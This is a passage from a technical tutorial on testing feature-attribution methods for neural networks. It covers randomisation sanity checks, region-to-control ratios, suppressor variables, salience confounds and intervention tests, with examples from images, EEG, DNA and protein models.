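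For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the attribution map. Some methods for deep networks barely respond to such changes. According to Wang and colleagues, these include guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. *Playing the Network Backward* recently reproduced the finding that some maps keep their structure even when every weight is random.

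A randomised network can also be a control for the region-to-control ratio. Its outputs may have a different scale, so we calculate $R$ separately for the trained and randomised networks and compare the two. If $R$ is 6 for the trained network and averages 4 for random networks of the same design, most of the trained network's ratio comes from the picture or the design. An object with sharp edges could produce this result.

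A method with a high localisation score may still fail these tests. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, ran twelve methods on simulated EEG, the brain's electrical activity as recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The networks classified one-second recordings by the timing, frequency or location of a planted signal. For timing and frequency, they measured the share $m$ of attribution that fell on the signal. For location, they used the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the true pattern, because every electrode picks up some of the signal.

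Grad-CAM and its variant ScoreCAM were best at finding the signal's location, followed by Grad-CAM++, another variant, and FullGrad, which combines gradients from the whole network. ScoreCAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad were also among the methods that changed least when the weights or labels were random. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but its coarse maps located signals poorly in time. DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input did well at finding all three kinds of signal and changed a lot under randomisation.

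Gradient saliency failed on EEG, although plain gradients had passed the 2018 tests on images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) had already shown that whether a method passes can depend on the task. That study put a digit and a shape in the same picture and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

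The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model that produces its own importance map. After randomisation, the overlap between the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps was 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity between the same maps was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Two unrelated maps with only positive scores have an expected cosine similarity of about $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For smooth maps with $v = 0.2$, that is 0.96.

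Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the opposite problem, that noisy methods pass too easily. Two noisy maps can look very different even if they share an underlying pattern, so a method may pass because its maps are noisy rather than because it responds to the weights. They also criticise taking absolute values, which discards the sign, and randomising layers from the output backwards. Early layers that haven't yet been randomised still pass on the same strong features, so even a faithful map may change little.

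Smooth MPRT, one of two proposed revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises the model's layers starting from the input side. For gradient methods, the maps from before and after randomisation were much more alike under this test than under the original, while the similarity for guided backpropagation hardly changed. On one network, the largest gap in similarity between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

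Efficient MPRT compares only the original network with a fully randomised one. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

Guided backpropagation ranks above the gradient methods on this test, reversing the 2018 conclusion. But the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are, so if randomisation moved the same scores to entirely different pixels, the result would be zero, as if the map hadn't changed.

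In a check of the tests' reliability, each revised version scored better than the original in 12 of 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between repeats. Random maps usually ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, as they should, but they sometimes outranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Every real method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the basic test. They advise against judging a method by any single measure.

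### Comparing architectures and tokenisers

A comparison of attribution methods should run every method on the same trained networks. To compare architectures, we keep the attribution method and its settings fixed and train each architecture with several random seeds. The architectures need the same training data, test inputs, references and controls, and the attributions need to explain the same kind of output, such as the score before conversion to a probability. Similar accuracies help, but the 327 networks show that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal ratios.

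The maps should also have the same resolution. Differences in resolution are a particular problem for DNA models with different tokenisers, the programs that divide a sequence into the units a model reads. HyenaDNA reads single letters, while DNABERT-2 reads tokens that average 4.6 letters in Han and Kim's random sequences. If a tokeniser divided the example sequence into TTAA, CACG, TGGA and TTCA, the motif CACGTG would fill the second token and half of the third. If these two tokens scored 0.8 and 0.4 per letter and the others scored 0.05, the G and A after the motif would get 0.4 each because they share a token with its last two letters, and $R$ would be 5.6. If that G and A had scored 0.05 like the rest of the background, $R$ would be 13.3.

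We can remove this difference by adding up the letter-level model's scores within the same token boundaries and calculating both ratios on tokens. We need to treat tokens that are only partly inside the motif the same way in both models, for example by leaving them out. Shuffling the sequence changes the token boundaries, so each shuffled control needs its own boundaries.

Deletion tests need a similar adjustment because masking single letters breaks up DNABERT-2's tokens. Han and Kim cite a study by Kurth and colleagues that avoids this by removing whole tokens from DNABERT-2's input and single letters from a convolutional network's input, while removing the same number of letters from both in each round.

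## Does a high ratio show that an explanation is correct?

A high ratio doesn't show by itself that an explanation is correct. It shows that a method gave more importance to one set of features than to another. Getting from there to a correct explanation takes four premises:

1. The informative region contains the evidence for the label.
2. The model uses that region.
3. The model doesn't use the control.
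4. The method gives features importance because the model uses them.

If the model uses the region and ignores the control, a correct map has a high ratio. But a map can also have a high ratio for some other reason, such as the region being brighter than its surroundings, so premise 4 doesn't follow from the rest.

People also draw two different conclusions from a high ratio. A researcher who already knows that the model uses the region may conclude that the method works. An engineer who already trusts the method may take the same ratio as evidence that the model uses the region. A single ratio can't support both conclusions, because each depends on assuming the other.

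### Regions that miss some of the evidence

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained networks to recognise AI-generated photographs in product reviews. They tested attribution maps on 368 photographs edited by AI tools, and defined the informative region as the one area each tool was instructed to change. But the tools also changed pixels outside that region. For the tool that made half of the edits, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside it, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for two other tools.

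In a picture with 34.5% of the change outside the region, a map that scored every changed pixel equally and every other pixel zero would have 65.5% of its importance inside. If the region filled a tenth of the picture, the map's $R$ would be 17 instead of infinite, and a map that missed the changes outside the region would get a higher $R$.

A region can also be too small because models can use the absence of a feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of pictures with a watermark along the top edge in one class and the bottom edge in the other. A network could choose the second class because the top edge is empty. Highlighting the empty edge would then be correct, but it would count as noise if the region covered only the watermark at the bottom. They recommend that the region include every place where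 a watermark could have appeared.

### Models that don't need the region

A region can contain evidence that the model does not use. *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict whether a protein causes allergies. The immune system recognises particular stretches of an allergen, called epitopes. Earlier papers had shown heatmaps of individual proteins that seemed to highlight these epitopes.

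The three networks had AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.974 on 1,377 held-out proteins. Yao and colleagues then compared attribution maps with the known epitopes of 61 allergens. Epitopes made up about a quarter of the residues, the amino acids in a protein's chain. In the table, precision is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring residues that lie in an epitope, where $k$ is the number of epitope residues in that protein. ESM-2 and DeepPlantAllergy are two of the networks:

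| Source of the scores | AUROC (95% interval) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 0.501 (0.499 to 0.502) | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients, ESM-2 | 0.476 (0.443 to 0.511) | 0.216 |
| Occlusion, ESM-2 | 0.496 (0.480 to 0.511) | 0.235 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepPlantAllergy | 0.524 (0.480 to 0.565) | 0.255 |
| Extra output trained on epitope labels | 0.634 (0.594 to 0.672) | 0.345 |

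No attribution method in the study did significantly better than random. The study doesn't calculate a region-to-control ratio, but we can estimate one by giving the top $k$ residues a score of 1 and the rest 0. For integrated gradients on ESM-2, the estimate is about 0.8, slightly below the chance level of 1.

The last row shows that a network can learn something about where the epitopes are. But training this extra output alongside the classifier improved neither the classification nor the match between attributions and epitopes.

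Integrated gradients did find residues that mattered to the model. Masking the 40% of residues that it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.238, while masking a random 40% raised it by 0.023. Yao and colleagues chose 40% from nine options using many of the same proteins, which favours integrated gradients, but the p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ would still be tiny after multiplying by nine. They tested only one network and one filler, and deletion tests can depend heavily on the filler.

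The low ratio is therefore weak evidence against integrated gradients, which seems to have correctly identified what this network used. When Yao and colleagues replaced each residue with each of the 19 alternatives, the network seemed to respond to general chemical properties such as charge, and it was no more sensitive to changes inside the epitopes than outside. As with the DNA tasks that fail the composition screen, the model can make its predictions without the annotated region. Incomplete annotations may also lower the scores, because some control residues may belong to epitopes missing from the database.

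Data built as a benchmark can have the same problem. In one earlier data set of dogs and birds, the background always revealed the label, and the designers expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on this data and found that it could classify the pictures from the animal alone, the background alone or both together, so a map that highlights the animal isn't necessarily wrong. They raise a similar objection to BAM, although Yang and Kim did check that removing a dog that was informative about the label lowered accuracy.

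### Suppressor variables

A model can also use features that carry no information about the label. Let $s$ be the signal that a model should predict and $d$ be independent noise, and suppose that the model sees two features:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The feature $x_2$ does not predict $s$ on its own, but the model needs it to remove the noise from $x_1$. A feature like this, which is unrelated to the label but which a model uses to cancel noise in other features, is called a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show that a model's weights are a poor guide to which features carry the signal.

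Now take $x_1$ as the informative region and $x_2$ as the control. The gradients are 1 and −1, so gradient saliency has an $R$ of 1, the same as an uninformative method. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives scores of $x_1$ and $-x_2$. With a signal of 1:

| Noise $d$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Output | $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 1.3 |
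| −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three maps accurately describe the same model. $R$ varies from 0.5 to 11 only because the inputs contain different amounts of noise for the model to remove. The importance assigned to $x_2$ is faithful, since setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 1 to $1 + d$, but it counts as noise in the ratio.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease raises the level of a marker in the body and is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can use the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A doctor who sees that the model uses sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

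They therefore proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label, and built a benchmark on this definition. They generated 100 data sets of 8 by 8 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. The signal was two blobs on the left of the image. A distractor unrelated to the label covered the upper blob and added another at the upper right. Any importance assigned to the right half counted as an error.

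At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but LIME and two methods that shuffle one feature at a time had AUROCs of only about 0.6 for locating the signal. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, was among the best. In the two-feature example, the covariance of $x_2$ with the output is zero, so the activation pattern would have an infinite $R$. But its map would not show that the model subtracts $x_2$.

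The main objection to the benchmark is that it grades methods on the data rather than on the model. A linear model's weights describe exactly what it computes, yet a method that reports them accurately loses points. Wilming and colleagues list the suppressor $x_2$ among the features that influence the model. They argue that people read a highlighted feature as related to the label, so a map that includes suppressors will mislead them. They also accept that a model may not use every informative feature, and one of their two measures penalises missed features much less than false positives.

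The right standard depends on what the map is for. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion about two ways of calculating Shapley values, after finding that one worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. Someone checking a lending model would want to know whether it uses an applicant's sex, even as a correction, whereas a biologist looking for the causes of a disease would prefer a map without suppressors.

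Requiring each feature to be related to the label also fails when features matter only in combination. If the label is the XOR of two random inputs, neither input alone predicts it, so both would count as unimportant, although together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that measures that consider one feature at a time ignore suppressors but miss interactions.

### Features that stand out

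The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, described in the first section, shows how a method can give a region high importance for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. The table gives the average enrichment $e$ of the watermarked area in watermarked pictures of cats, for the three groups of networks:

| Watermark in training | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | LRP-αβ | Edge filter |
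| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More common in one class | 1.38 | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| Equally common in both | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| Absent | 1.82 | 2.44 | 3.18 | 1.79 |

(Deconvolution resembles the gradient but keeps only positive values on the way back through the network. LRP-αβ is a variant of LRP.)

The attribution methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. For integrated gradients, these enrichments correspond to an $R$ of about 3.0 in those networks and 2.2 in networks for which the watermark was informative during training. Across all test pictures, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in enrichment, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained 2% to 3% of it.

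Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that 0 meant the brightest colour instead of the darkest. The networks were about as accurate as before. But for the two groups that had seen watermarks in training, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and another variant of LRP now gave the area less importance when it contained a watermark than when it didn't. The edge filter gives the same result under either encoding, so these three methods seem to respond more to the size of pixel values than to edges. We would expect this of integrated gradients with a reference of zero, because the method multiplies by the difference from the reference.

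A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, with separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. For another group, darker and brighter pictures were equally common in both classes, and for a third, all pictures had normal lightness. The measure was the importance of the lightness channel divided by the average importance of the three channels.

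The first group relied on lightness, since its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with the class. But in all three groups, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darker and brighter pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to rely on it.

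Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience drives attribution more than informativeness does. Some of the importance on the watermark may still have been faithful, because the watermark did affect the networks' output. Adding watermarks mostly to dogs lowered the AUROC of the networks that had never seen them from 0.90 to 0.85. The networks that saw the watermark equally often in both classes may have used it as a suppressor. The study shares two authors with the linear benchmark and, like it, is limited to testing whether importance follows informativeness instead of use. It also covers only one network design. The results with reversed colours are stronger evidence against treating the ratio as a measure of use, because a network's reliance on a watermark shouldn't depend on whether white is stored as 0 or 1.

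An edge detector can get a good ratio without any access to the model, because objects in photographs have outlines and texture, backgrounds are often plain or blurred, and planted features tend to stand out. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* noted that edge detectors can highlight features that appear relevant to the predicted class.

On the edited photographs, Kuturin and colleagues compared an edge map with integrated gradients in two ways. The first was the share of importance inside the edited area, which the table also converts roughly to $R$. The second was how much further the network's score fell when they blurred a map's highest-scoring areas than when they blurred those of a random map:

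| Map | Share inside the edit | Approximate $R$ | Extra fall in score (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.168 | 1.0 | |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 1.3 | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) |
| Edge map | 0.252 | 1.7 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |

The edge map has the higher ratio, but only integrated gradients did clearly better than the random map at finding areas that affected the network. Image studies that report a ratio should also report the ratio of an edge map on the same images, which takes very little computation.

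### Models built to need a planted feature

Researchers can make most of the premises true by designing the data. Zhou, Booth and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They altered part of every picture in one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a patch. A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it.

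Of 100 networks trained this way, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map for these networks would put nearly all its importance on the altered area, but none of the five attribution methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance in altered areas that covered about 40% of the picture, which corresponds to an $R$ of about 3.3. The importance outside the altered area almost certainly reflects an error or a suppressor, though the same result might seem good on an ordinary photograph.

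Coin-flip labels don't rule out suppressors. For example, a network may compare a patch with the rest of the picture to judge whether the patch has been brightened. The rest of the picture then affects the output without carrying any information about the label. The disconnected grids that Rao and colleagues used avoid this problem because the control can't affect the output.

Another way to make a network depend on a known feature is to give it a backdoor by training it to return a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. The benchmark in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) is based on such networks.

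These designs are less realistic than ordinary data because a network trained on coin-flip labels has only one thing to learn, while most real networks combine many weak and overlapping clues. Zhou, Booth and colleagues also tried keeping the original label with probability $r$, which makes the bird useful evidence again. But the altered area's correct share of the credit then becomes a range, which widens as $r$ rises and the task becomes more like real data. If we use Shapley values to divide the credit for a perfect network's accuracy between the altered area and the rest of the picture, the altered area's share can be anything from $1.5 - r$ to 1. With coin flips, $r$ is 0.5 and the share must be 1. With $r = 0.8$ it can be anything from 0.7 to 1, and with the original labels, from 0.5 to 1.

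Planted features also often stand out, which favours methods that respond to salience. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks whose planted features match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings. Artificial tests are still useful as a first step. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend training a model that has to use a known feature, and checking that the attribution method finds it, before applying the method to the model of interest.

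### Interventions to run alongside the ratio

Even with a correct map, we can't predict what would happen if a feature changed. Take two models with a single input, $f(x) = x$ and $h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both output 0 at a reference of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both. Raising the input to 1.5 raises $f$ to 1.5 but lowers $h$ to 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Models with identical maps also have identical ratios, so we can distinguish them only by changing the input.

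Three interventions test the premises more directly:

1. **Change the region and leave the rest of the input alone.** This tests whether the model uses the region. For DNA, we can shuffle just the motif, and for a planted watermark, we can run the model on the same picture without it.
2. **Change the control and leave the region alone.** In the suppressor example with a signal of 1 and noise of 3, setting $x_2$ to zero moves the output from 1 to 4, which reveals that the model uses it.
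3. **Change the features that the map ranks highest.** The comparison is with changing equally many random features, and, for images, the features that an edge map ranks highest. This tests the method and doesn't require knowing the informative region.

These tests need a model that responds to the input, and they need more than one filler. An earlier network in the study by Kuturin and colleagues classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no attribution map beat a random one on it. On the network they finally chose, 12 of 17 maps beat a random one. On the earlier network, changing the filler from a blur to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for one family of methods.

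Together with the ratio, the results narrow down the possible explanations:

| Ratio | Output when the region changes | Output when the control changes | Output when the top-ranked features change | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Moves | Stays the same | Moves | The map reflects what the model uses |
| High | Stays the same | Moves | Stays the same | The region stands out, but the model uses something else |
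| Low | Stays the same | Moves | Moves | The map is faithful, but the model doesn't need the region |
| Low | Moves | Moves | Moves | The model uses both, perhaps with suppressors in the control |
| Low | Moves | Stays the same | Stays the same | The method missed what the model uses |

An output that stays the same is weaker evidence than one that moves, as in the earlier example with two copies of a motif.
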